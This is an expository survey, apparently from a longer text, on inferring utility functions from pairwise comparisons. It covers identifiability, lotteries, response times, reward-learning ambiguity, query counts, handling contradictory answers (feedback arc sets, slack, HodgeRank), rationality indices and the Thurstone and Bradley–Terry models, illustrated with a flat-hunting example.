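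A more flexible additive function, u₁(space) + u₂(closeness), also restricts the spacing. Suppose she finds a flat with 2 for space and 5 for closeness exactly as good as one with 4 and 4, and a flat with 4 and 5 exactly as good as one with 7 and 4. In both cases, extra space makes up for the same loss of closeness, so going from 2 to 4 in space must add as much utility as going from 4 to 7. With enough answers like these, the learner can work out the shape of both functions. The learner can still choose the unit, which must be the same for both functions, and a constant to add to each. Squaring the total utility would keep the order of the flats, but the result would no longer be a sum of this form.

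Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, prove that a learner can identify two people's value functions even without knowing who gave which answer. They ask both people for the value that would make two options equally good. In one example, a car with a range of 200 km costs €30,000, and each person names the price that would make a car with a range of 400 km just as attractive. One says €34,000 and the other €43,000, but the learner doesn't know who said which.

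Auriau and colleagues assume that each function consists of straight lines between known breakpoints. Questions about values that lie between the same breakpoints reveal the two people's rates of exchange between the features. Questions that cross a breakpoint then show which rates on either side of it belong to the same person. If both people answer without error, a finite number of questions is enough to recover their functions. However, each answer is an exact amount, which gives the learner more information than a simple comparison would. To find the €34,000 with comparisons, the learner would have to try a series of prices.

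*CPR-IE* (2026), which proposes a measure of efficiency for AI systems, shows that even with a linear utility function, comparisons can't separate the weights if one feature is an exact linear function of the others. For example, if space and closeness added up to 10 for every flat in the city, her choices would reveal only which of the two matters more to her.

Shared weights can connect alternatives that nobody has compared. Comparisons within London and within Paris can show how a London flat ranks against a Paris one if the same weights apply in both cities, but not if each flat has its own unrelated utility. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that the learner can sometimes identify a linear utility function from noisy comparisons too, even if the comparison graph is in separate pieces.

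None of this tests whether the formula describes her attitude to risk. Two people could rank all flats by the same weighted average, and so make identical comparisons between them, even if one were much more cautious about applying for B.

### Asking about lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that choices between lotteries determine the spacing between utilities. If C has utility 0 and B has utility 1, the learner can start by asking whether the person would give up A for an even chance of B or C. If she would, the utility of A is below 0.5, and the learner next offers B with a probability of 1/4, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after seven answers the learner knows the utility of A to within 1/128.

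*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives a general condition for determining the utilities of K prizes from how often someone chooses each lottery. If the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, choices among K lotteries can determine the utilities of the other prizes, provided that no lottery is a combination of the rest and the choices link all the lotteries.

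When the prizes are amounts of money, choices between lotteries give no information about the utility of amounts that don't appear in any of the lotteries. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) proves that if the lotteries have finitely many outcomes, some piecewise linear utility function fits the choices as well as any other function does. A curve through the same points would fit equally well, so the learner has to assume the function's shape between those points.

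### Asking how strong a preference is

People can also compare the strengths of their preferences. Figueira, Greco and Słowiński (2007), in *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder*, introduce a method called GRIP, which accepts statements such as "I prefer x to y at least as much as I prefer w to z". Each statement becomes another linear constraint:

U(x) − U(y) ≥ U(w) − U(z)

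One such statement would settle the question about A and D. Suppose the person says that she prefers B to A at least as much as she prefers A to C. With the weighted average, this means

4 − 7w ≥ 11w − 5

or w ≤ 1/2. D is now necessarily at least as good as A. If the same utilities also describe her attitude to risk, the application for B is at least as good as signing for A.

GRIP also accepts statements about a single feature, for example that raising space from 2 to 4 matters at least as much as raising it from 6 to 8. The person only has to make the statements she feels sure about. Figueira and colleagues contrast this with older methods that require a judgment about every pair.

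With three flats, her statement shows only that A is no higher than the midpoint between C and B. To locate A more precisely, the learner would need other alternatives to compare the gaps with. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a full ranking of the utility differences determines the utility function except for its zero and unit.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for a better answer from a language model, then tested whether plain comparisons already contain this information. They trained one model on the amounts and another on the comparisons, and used both to predict the amounts for new pairs. The first model's squared error was 56% smaller. It had the advantage of training on the kind of number it had to predict, but the gap should have been much smaller if the strength of people's preferences could be inferred equally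 well from the comparisons.

### Response times and other indirect evidence

Saying how strong a preference is takes extra effort. The time people take to choose may be an easier source of evidence, since they tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

Psychologists often describe choices and how long they take with the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a fixed amount. In the version that *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses, the evidence builds up at an average rate equal to the difference in utility, so a large difference usually leads to a quick choice. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) shows that if this model is correct and utility is linear, a learner can combine choices and times to get an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where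 n is the number of answers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the times to estimate the average preference of a group whose members disagree, which is hard from choices alone if the learner doesn't know who made them.

However, some people are always quick, and long texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the response times, and only among similar comparisons, such as those by the same person. It trains a utility function to give the preferred item the higher utility, with a larger difference for comparisons made faster. The method also works with other evidence of how strong a preference is.

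In simulations, where the researchers knew the true utilities, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as a standard Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. The advantage was largest when the simulated times contained no noise.

They then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers from language models. They tried three kinds of evidence and tested the results on a benchmark called RewardBench 2:

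- When they treated agreement among the four people as a sign of a strong preference, the score was 3.0 percentage points higher than with the Bradley–Terry model.
- When they used people's own statements that a preference was slight or clear, the score rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response times did not help.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times were uninformative because people also had to give reasons and rate several qualities of each answer. So the experiment doesn't rule out response times as evidence, and they cite earlier studies in which response times improved other models' predictions. But ResponseRank has succeeded with response times only in simulations. The gain from agreement also needs careful interpretation, because four people can agree about a difference that none of them considers important.

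### Reward functions that comparisons cannot tell apart

When people compare an AI agent's behaviour, the goal is usually to infer a reward for every step, although people may judge only the whole trajectory. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data.

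They assume that people judge a trajectory by its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the order of the returns unchanged. So does any change to the reward for steps the agent can never take. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward R for going from s to s′ by action a with

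R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Each state's potential is added to the sum when the agent arrives in that state and subtracted when the agent takes its next step, so only the potential of the starting state remains. If all starting states have the same potential, all returns change by the same amount.

Suppose a delivery robot goes from the lobby to a corridor and then to an office, where its task ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The table compares the original rewards with the rewards we get from a potential of 5 for the corridor and 0 for the lobby and the office.

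| Reward function | Lobby to corridor | Corridor to office | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| With potential shaping | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

If the robot reached the corridor and stayed there forever, its return would be 0 with the rewards in the second row, as it is with the original rewards. The −0.5 it would get at every step there would cancel the reward for reaching the corridor. No comparison between complete trajectories can show which reward function is right.

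Comparing parts of trajectories can distinguish a reward function from versions altered by potential shaping. If someone judges only what happens in each fragment and is indifferent between a robot entering a corridor and one doing nothing, a shaped reward that favors either one is wrong. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparing all possible fragments this way rules out potential shaping. In some environments, this leaves only the unit of reward undetermined.

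How much comparisons determine also depends on how people judge behaviour. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites Knox and colleagues, who found that the learner can identify more about the reward if people judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available.

Often the ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping and a change of unit never affect which policy is best, so a developer who only wants the best policy for the same environment can use any of the reward functions that differ in just these ways. The ambiguity matters more when actions have random results. An action is then a lottery over trajectories, and the order of the trajectories doesn't show whether the action is worth the risk, just as the order of the flats doesn't show whether to apply for B. According to Skalse and colleagues, comparisons between lotteries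 over trajectories would remove this problem, although they wouldn't rule out potential shaping.

A new environment can cause more trouble. If the robot moves from a building without stairs to one with stairs, the learned rewards for using stairs may be arbitrary.

### How many questions it takes

There are 1,000! ways to rank 1,000 flats without ties. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rankings. Since log₂(1,000!) is about 8,529.4, any method needs at least 8,530 answers to identify some rankings. That is far fewer than the 499,500 possible pairs. One sorting method comes close to this minimum, never needing more than 8,977 answers. It adds the flats to a sorted list one at a time, comparing each with the flat in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

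If utility is a weighted average of two features, the learner needs at most 19 comparisons to rank all 1,000 flats. As the weight w on the first feature increases, each pair of flats swaps order at most once. The 499,500 pairs therefore divide the possible weights into at most 499,501 intervals, each with one ranking. The learner lists the values of w at which two flats swap and asks about the pair whose value is in the middle. The answer rules out about half of the intervals, and the learner repeats the process with the rest. Nineteen answers are enough because they can distinguish 2¹⁹ = 524,288 intervals.

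For the four flats, the values are 1/4, 1/3, 5/11, 1/2 and 4/7, so only 6 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. The person's two comparisons rule out all but two of these 6 rankings, (B, A, D, C) and (B, D, A, C).

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies a more general model with d features, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers the objects closest to it. Linear utility is the special case in which the ideal point is extremely far away. For large n, the number of possible rankings of n objects is roughly proportional to n²ᵈ. With 1,000 objects and two features, there are about 125 billion possible rankings, so the learner needs at least 37 answers to identify some of them.

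Their algorithm puts the objects in random order and ranks them one at a time:

1. Take the next object and consider each object that already has a place in the ranking.
2. Check whether the earlier answers and the objects' features already determine which of the two the person prefers.
3. If they do, record the preference without asking. Otherwise, ask her.

The check in step 2 is again the test for a necessary preference. Most questions are unnecessary because the region that contains the ideal point shrinks quickly. If all possible rankings are equally likely, the average number of questions is at most a constant times d × log n. In simulations with 100 objects and up to 100 features, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

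Random questions are far less efficient. With 1,000 objects and two features, Jamieson and Nowak's formula implies that a learner would have to ask about more than 350,000 random pairs to have an even chance of knowing the whole ranking. The pairs that distinguish the last few possible rankings are rare, so a random selection is likely to miss some. A learner that needs only an approximate ranking can ask fewer random questions.

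These figures assume that the answers contain no errors and that the model is right. Jamieson and Nowak also tested a version that tolerates errors, using human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. With a two-dimensional model, it used answers for 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgments on 31% of all pairs. The model, fitted to the full set of judgments, disagreed on 23%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from describing the sounds with only two dimensions or from inconsistency in the judgments, and asking about more pairs would not have removed it.

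### Choosing the next question

With several features, a learner can choose a question that splits the remaining possible weights near their centre, as Zilberstein and colleagues did. A Bayesian learner can instead choose the question whose two answers seem closest to equally likely. For the flats, the Bayesian learner with a linear function would ask about A and D, because it gave A a 61% chance of being preferred and its predictions for every other pair are already certain.

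The best question also depends on what the learner needs to know. If the person only wants the best of the four flats, the learner can stop asking, because B is best for every weight that fits. If someone else rents B before she does, the choice is between A and D, and one more answer will settle it.

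## What can be done when comparisons contradict each other?

Suppose the person looking for a flat adds that she prefers C to B. She has already said that she prefers B to A and A to C, so her answers form a cycle and no utility function satisfies all three. The difference vectors (−3, 4), (6, −5) and (−3, 1) add up to zero, which proves that no weights fit her answers.

Allowing ties lets the learner find a function that fits the comparisons, but the function is useless. If the preferred flat in each comparison only has to be at least as good as the other, then u(B) ≥ u(A) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(B), so all three flats must have the same utility. A linear function a × space + b × closeness gives them the same utility only if a and b are both zero, and then it rates every flat in the city equally.

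Computer scientists call a utility function that gives every outcome the same utility trivial. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005) requires strict inequalities to rule it out. But when comparisons contradict each other, no function satisfies all the strict inequalities. *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) points out that real decision makers are rarely consistent, so methods that assume consistency may find only the trivial function.

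To infer anything more useful, the learner has to treat some of the person's comparisons as errors. The methods below differ in what they count as an error.

### Reversing the fewest comparisons

The learner can assume that only a few of her answers are wrong. It then looks for the smallest set of arrows in the comparison graph whose removal leaves no cycle, called a minimum feedback arc set. Reversing these arrows also leaves no cycle. Once they are removed, the learner can order the alternatives to fit all the remaining arrows. Each removed arrow must run against that order, since otherwise it could have stayed, so reversing it makes it fit.

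For the three flats, reversing any one comparison removes the contradiction. If the learner reverses C ≻ B, the ranking is B ≻ A ≻ C. If it reverses A ≻ C, the ranking is C ≻ B ≻ A, and if it reverses B ≻ A, the ranking is A ≻ C ≻ B. Her answers give no reason to choose one of these rankings over the others.

The features narrow the choice a little. If utility is a weighted average of the features, with weight w on space, only four orders of these flats are possible.

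| Weight on space | Order | Comparisons violated |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | C, B, A | A ≻ C |
| 1/4 to 5/11 | B, C, A | A ≻ C and C ≻ B |
| 5/11 to 4/7 | B, A, C | C ≻ B |
| Above 4/7 | A, B, C | B ≻ A and C ≻ B |

The order A, C, B is missing because it would require negative weights on both features, which would mean she prefers a cramped flat far from work. The weights that violate only one comparison lie in two separate ranges, so the learner can't safely average them. For example, the average of 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.3, which violates two comparisons.

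The learner can try every order of three flats, but finding the best order of many flats can be very hard. In *Ranking tournaments* (2006), Alon proved that the problem is NP-hard even when the data contain exactly one comparison for every pair, as in a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone else once. An algorithm that always solved an NP-hard problem quickly would also provide fast solutions to a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

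Small cases can still be solved exactly. Twenty flats have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders but only about a million subsets, and a program can find the best order for each subset using the best orders for smaller subsets. Another exact method is integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) notes that integer programs are much slower to solve than linear ones, but that economists have used them to test other models of choice on fairly large datasets.

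For larger problems, the learner can settle for a nearly optimal order. If the data cover every pair, it can sort the alternatives by how many comparisons they win, as *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* recommends. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives a slower method with a stronger guarantee. The user picks a tolerance, such as 1%, and the algorithm finds an order that violates at most 1% more comparisons than the best one. Its running time is polynomial in the number of alternatives for any fixed tolerance. When many pairs are missing, the known guarantees are much weaker.

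### Allowing slack

Counting violations treats a near miss and a gross contradiction alike. The learner can instead give each comparison some slack, the amount by which the function may violate the constraint, and make the total slack as small as possible. For the flats, the program is to minimize ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ subject to

- U(B) − U(A) ≥ ε − ξ₁
- U(A) − U(C) ≥ ε − ξ₂
- U(C) − U(B) ≥ ε − ξ₃
- ξ₁, ξ₂, ξ₃ ≥ 0

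This is the variant of UTA that attaches errors to comparisons, and it is still a linear program.

If utility is a weighted average and ε is 0.1, the solution is w ≈ 0.464. The utilities are 5.54 for B, 5.07 for D, 4.78 for A and 4.68 for C. The function satisfies B ≻ A and A ≻ C, and all of the slack, about 0.95, goes to C ≻ B. A weight below 1/4 can also violate just one comparison, but it needs a total slack of more than 2.4 because it puts C far above A. Minimizing slack therefore separates two options that are tied on the number of violated comparisons. But the utility differences between the flats depend on the learner's formula, and with a different formula, the solution could violate a different comparison.

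The soft-margin method, which adds slack to the large-margin algorithm, returns the trivial function for these three comparisons. The target margin is 1 on each comparison, and the method minimizes a² + b² plus a penalty on the total slack. The three difference vectors add up to zero, so the three margins also add up to zero for any weights, and the total slack is at least 3. Setting both weights to zero gives a total slack of 3 and also minimizes a² + b², so it is the best solution however large the penalty. The weighted average avoids this only because its weights have to add up to 1.

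Real answers may need little slack to fit a utility function. In *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, Banzhaf (2026) applied the idea to a survey about the southern Appalachian Mountains, where acid rain has damaged streams, forests and bird populations. Residents chose repeatedly from menus of possible improvements with different costs, and Banzhaf looked for utility functions that explained their choices with the smallest total error. 97% of the observations required no error, and 88% of households were perfectly consistent. The average error was worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in a standard model that assumes random influences on every choice.

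This fit may be good partly because Banzhaf allowed tastes to differ between households, and because each household made only a few choices and so had few chances to contradict itself. He also shows that the errors can be interpreted in more than one way, since a mistake by someone with fixed tastes looks exactly like a correct choice by someone whose tastes briefly changed.

### Least squares on the comparison graph

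Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, spread the error over all the comparisons. Their method, known as HodgeRank, starts with a number Y for each compared pair that says how strongly the person (or a group) prefers x to y. It then looks for the utilities that minimize

Σ (u(x) − u(y) − Y)²

where the sum runs over the compared pairs, and pairs with more comparisons count for more. This is a standard least-squares problem, so it avoids the computational difficulty of finding the fewest reversals.

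Suppose she says that she prefers B to A by 4 points, A to C by 4 points and C to B by 1 point. If these numbers came from a utility function, they would add up to zero, because the comparisons form a loop that ends at the flat where it started. Instead they add up to 9. Least squares subtracts a third of that total, 3, from each number, which leaves 1, 1 and −2. Utilities of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C give exactly these differences.

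The method has split her answers into two parts:

| Comparison | Her answer | Part from a utility function | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A over C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C over B | 1 | −2 | 3 |

This is an example of a Hodge decomposition. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original numbers (6 + 27 = 33). The cyclic part accounts for 27/33 of the total, or 82%, so the order B, A, C describes her answers badly. Jiang and colleagues consider this warning as important as the ranking, and call it a "certificate of reliability". *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) points out that methods based on PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, provide only the ranking.

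We can split the cyclic part again to show where the contradictions arise. The curl comes from contradictions among three alternatives that have all been compared with each other, and the harmonic part comes from longer loops. For example, the person might say B ≻ A, A ≻ C, C ≻ D and D ≻ B when nobody has asked her about A and D or about B and C. Her four answers form a loop, but no three of the flats do.

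If most of the inconsistency is curl, the ranking may still be reliable on a coarse scale. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first.

HodgeRank suits data that include the strength of each preference. With plain comparisons, the learner has to invent the strengths, usually by setting every Y to 1. This is the same regression on invented differences that, in the earlier example, penalized a function for putting B five points above A. It still gives a sensible order when every pair is compared once, because each alternative's utility then depends only on how many comparisons it wins, with more wins giving a higher utility.

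If the person says only B ≻ A, A ≻ C and C ≻ B, every Y is 1 and each flat wins once. Least squares gives all three flats the same utility and assigns all three comparisons to the cyclic part.

### A neural network trained on loops

A small experiment, described on an online forum, tested how a neural network handles contradictory comparisons. The experimenter trained it on pairs from a list of items with a known order, using the same loss as RankNet. With consistent answers, the loss fell almost to zero after 20,000 steps, and the network assigned utilities in the right order with roughly equal gaps. When the experimenter made 10% of the answers random, the network still recovered the order. About half of those random answers would have been right by chance, so only around 5% of the comparisons were wrong.

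The experimenter then added loops. The network still recovered the original order reasonably well, but it placed the utilities of items near a loop closer together. The experimenter hoped this might reveal how close the items really were, since people are more likely to confuse things they value about equally.

The loss for a balanced cycle is lowest when all its items have the same utility, so the network would move their utilities together even if the person held all three preferences firmly. Similar utilities therefore don't show that the loops came from near-ties. The equal gaps in the first run aren't evidence of how strong the preferences are either.

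Two commenters saw no need for a neural network with so few items, since the learner could store one number per item or use a rating system like the one in chess. The experimenter agreed that the network was overkill here, but replied that it can also rate new items that resemble old ones. Another commenter noted that the Hodge decomposition gives a unique answer by direct calculation.

The experimenter had also asked how inconsistent preferences must become before nobody can infer a utility function from them. A commenter answered that there is no such point, because some function always fits best, even if it fits badly. The experimenter suggested comparing the function with a coin flip, since a function that predicts the person's answers no better than that has captured nothing. The same commenter doubted that a learner should approximate very inconsistent preferences at all, and thought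 an AI system might instead point out the contradictions and ask the person to resolve them.

### Reverse one comparison, or rate all three equal?

Suppose someone prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to mint, and mint to vanilla. One commenter compared the two ways of repairing this cycle to advice from two coaches. The first coach uses least squares and tells her to consider all three flavors equally good from now on. The second wants to keep as many of her preferences as possible and tells her to reverse one of them. The commenter would choose the first coach for someone who dislikes breaking cycles arbitrarily, and the second for someone who thinks losing her preferences is worse.

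Reversing one comparison predicts the answers of the person looking for a flat better than rating the flats equally does. If she gave the same three answers again, the order B, A, C would predict two of them correctly. A learner that rates the flats equally would have to guess, and would get one and a half right on average.

Equal ratings are usually safer when a program acts on her behalf. Any of the three flats can come first, depending on which comparison the learner reverses, so a program that signed a lease for B would be relying on an arbitrary choice. Equal utilities show that her answers don't favour any of the three and that it would be worth asking her again. They also don't invent a gap between B and C that could affect a later decision about risk.

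The choice matters less when the cycle is unbalanced. If she prefers B to A by 4 points, A to C by 4 and C to B by only 1, the smallest change that removes the cycle is to reverse the weak preference for C over B. This gives the order B, A, C, which is also the order least squares gives.

### Random deviations from a true utility function

A learner can also assume that the person has a true utility function and sometimes departs from it at random. This gives another justification for reversing the fewest comparisons. Suppose she gives each answer wrongly with the same probability p, independently of the others. If an order contradicts k of her n answers, the probability of those answers is

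pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When p is below 1/2, this is largest for the order with the smallest k. With one answer per pair, the three-flat cycle still has three equally probable explanations. But if she answers each question ten times, and chooses B over A nine times and C over B only six, the learner has good reason to doubt C ≻ B first.

Nielsen and Jensen take this view of behaviour in general. They work with influence diagrams, which show a person's decisions, the chance events that affect them and the utilities of the results. The learner knows the probabilities and observes what she does. For example, if she signs for flat A instead of taking an even chance of B or C, a consistent person would have

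u(A) > 0.5 × u(B) + 0.5 × u(C)

If she takes the chance in the same situation the next day, the inequality reverses and no utility function fits both decisions. Nielsen and Jensen interpret such conflicts as random deviations. They propose two algorithms. One learns from a batch of observations, while the other adapts to new observations and so suits people whose preferences change over time. In their tests, both converged towards the true utility function even with very few observations.

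The two algorithms correspond to different explanations of a contradiction. If she made a mistake, an old answer is worth as much as a new one, but if she changed her mind, the old answer was correct when she gave it and the learner should now give it less weight. A single contradiction rarely shows which explanation is right. Hansen and colleagues developed related methods and tested them on drifting, fluctuating and noisy behaviour, using different policies for resolving conflicts.

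### Measuring how inconsistent people are

Economists often want to know how inconsistent someone's choices are, not just whether they violate GARP. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. It measures how much of each budget we would have to ignore to remove the contradictions.

For a number e between 0 and 1, we count a purchase as evidence that the shopper preferred it to another basket only if that other basket cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e for which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

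The shopper who bought rice and beans spent €5 each week, and the other week's basket would have cost her €4. At e = 0.8, neither purchase still shows a strict preference, so her index is 0.8. If the other basket had cost €4.75 in the second week, her index would be 0.95, because weakening one of the two comparisons is enough to break the cycle.

In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed a different index, the size of the largest consistent set of choices. Finding that set is equivalent to dropping the fewest comparisons. The index is two out of three for the three flats and one purchase out of two for the shopper. This method can discard a choice even when a tiny adjustment to the budget would remove the contradiction. The index is also hard to compute, for the same reason that the minimum feedback arc set is.

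Other measures count different costs:

- Varian's index allows a separate budget adjustment for each choice, which shows where the inconsistency is greatest.
- The money pump index is the profit a trader could make from the contradiction. The trader could buy each of the shopper's baskets at the prices that make it cost €4 and sell it to her at the prices at which she pays €5, for a total profit of €2.
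- The swaps index, from *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, looks for the preference order that comes closest to the person's choices. For each choice, it counts how many available alternatives the order ranks above the one she picked. With only two alternatives at a time, this is the number of reversed comparisons.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured how consistent the choices of 1,182 Dutch adults were. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed each round. The computer picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants received money for one randomly chosen round.

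| Group | Average Afriat index |
|---|---|
| 1,182 Dutch adults, 25 choices each | 0.881 |
| 93 students and staff at Berkeley, 50 choices each | 0.954 |
| 25,000 simulated people choosing at random | 0.659 |

The Dutch participants were therefore much more consistent than chance, but only 22.8% had no violations at all. Another 22.4% had some violations but scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian suggested for treating someone as nearly consistent. Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, reported a median score of 0.930, while the least consistent tenth scored 0.676 or less, close to the average for random choices.

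Choi and colleagues suggest that violations may occur because people miscalculate or click in the wrong place, because they use simple rules to avoid a hard calculation, or because something the researchers did not observe changed their preferences between rounds. The index doesn't distinguish between these causes. It does seem to measure more than how accurately people click, because participants whose index was one standard deviation higher had about 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for income, education and other differences.

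A perfect score also doesn't mean that someone chose well. A participant who always put every point in the same account would have an index of 1, because her choices would maximize the points in that account. But both accounts were equally likely to count, so whenever hers was the more expensive one, using the other would have given her the same chance of winning more points. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the accounts swapped and recalculated the index. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

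## How do learners use noisy comparisons, and what do they recover?

The indices above treat inconsistency as a departure from some consistent set of preferences, but a learner can also use it as evidence. Someone who loves one flat and can't stand another will choose the same one every time, but if she likes two flats almost equally, she may choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. How often she changes her answer is therefore evidence of how close the two flats are in her preferences.

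*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from the observation that people sometimes choose differently when they face the same options again, even if nothing relevant seems to have changed. To learn from such choices, we need a link function, which turns the difference in utility between two options into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

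### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first widely used link function in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. One of his examples is a person judging which of two samples of handwriting is better. She has an internal response to the quality of each sample, which Thurstone called the discriminal process. He left open whether it was "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical". Her response to the same sample varies from one occasion to the next, and she picks whichever sample produces the stronger response on that occasion.

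For the flats, this means that she compares u(B) + ε_B with u(A) + ε_A, where the ε's are random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation r, the difference between the two noise terms is also normal, with standard deviation

s = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

The probability that she chooses B is then

P(B ≻ A) = Φ((u(B) − u(A))/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For example, if she chooses B in 84% of her answers, B must be about one s above A, because Φ(1) is about 0.84.

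Comparisons alone are not enough to estimate this many unknowns. In Thurstone's Case V, s is the same for every pair. He used it in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. The proportions in that study came from a group of people who judged each pair once, so they partly reflected disagreement between people.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most learners now use a different link function. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed it in 1952. In Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey of the subject, each alternative has a positive strength γ, and

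P(B ≻ A) = γ_B/(γ_B + γ_A)

An alternative with three times the strength of another wins three comparisons out of four. If we define utility as u = ln γ, this becomes the logistic function of the utility difference:

P(B ≻ A) = f(u(B) − u(A)), with f(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A utility difference of 1 gives a 73% probability that she chooses B, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The difference is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, that she chooses B.

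The model follows from random noise too, if the noise has a Gumbel distribution. This looks like a normal distribution with a longer tail on the right, and the probability that the noise is at most t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ). The derivation takes three steps:

1. For each flat, let T = e^−(u + ε). The flat with the higher noisy utility has the smaller T.
2. The probability that T is greater than t works out as exp(−γt), where γ = eᵘ. This is how long we would have to wait for an event that occurs at random at an average rate of γ.
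3. The comparison is therefore a race between two events with rates γ_B and γ_A. The probability that B's event happens first is its share of the total rate, γ_B/(γ_B + γ_A).

The Bradley–Terry model is attractive mainly because it is easy to fit and adds little beyond the data, even though few people would say that their minds produce Gumbel noise in particular. Fang and colleagues mention a result that makes precise how little it adds. Among all the sets of probabilities that match each alternative's average success rate, the model's has the highest entropy, a measure of randomness.

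Both models imply strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if she chooses B over A at least half the time and A over C at least half the time, she must choose B over C at least as often as she makes either of those choices. This holds for any model in which the probability of choosing one alternative over another depends only on the difference in their utilities and increases with it. Such models also have few parameters. For 1,000 flats, a full table of probabilities has 499,500 separate entries, while the Bradley–Terry model has 999 parameters, one fewer than the number of flats because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged.

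### Surprising answers

To fit the model, a learner looks for the utilities that make the person's answers most probable. This is called maximum likelihood estimation. If she gives her answers independently, we can multiply their probabilities, and it is easier to work with the logarithm of the product:

log-likelihood = Σ ln f(u(preferred) − u(other))

The sum runs over all her answers. Its negative is the loss Burges and colleagues used to train RankNet, so they were already fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

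For a single answer with a utility difference of d, the slope of ln f(d) is

1 − f(d)

Each answer pushes the two utilities apart or together with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the answer she did not choose. Suppose the model gives B a 95% chance of being chosen over A. If she chooses B, the answer pushes the utilities apart with a force of 0.05. If she chooses A, it pushes them together with a force of 0.95, 19 times as strong. The pushes balance if she chooses B 95 times out of 100, because 95 × 0.05 equals 5 × 0.95.

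The same balance holds with many alternatives. At the best fit, each alternative's expected number of wins under the model equals its observed number of wins.

If utility is a linear function of the features, the gradient with respect to the weights is the sum of the difference vectors, each multiplied by 1 − f(d). In the earlier gradient descent example, the model initially gave each answer a probability of one half, so the first step was 0.1 times half the sum of (−3, 4) and (6, −5).

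One drawback of these models is that they give a careless click on an easy pair the same low probability as a real change of mind. The logistic link limits the damage because the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the utility difference never exceeds 1 in size. Under the normal link, the gradient from an unexpected answer is unbounded and grows roughly in proportion to the utility difference, so a few careless clicks on easy pairs can change the fit a lot.

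### How noise reveals spacing

Suppose the person looking for a flat answers the same questions many times. She chooses B over A 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If she always gave the same answers, we would learn only the order B, A, C. Because her answers vary, we can use the logistic link to infer a utility gap of 1 between B and A and a gap of 2 between A and C. B and C are then 3 apart, so the link predicts that she will choose B over C 95% of the time.

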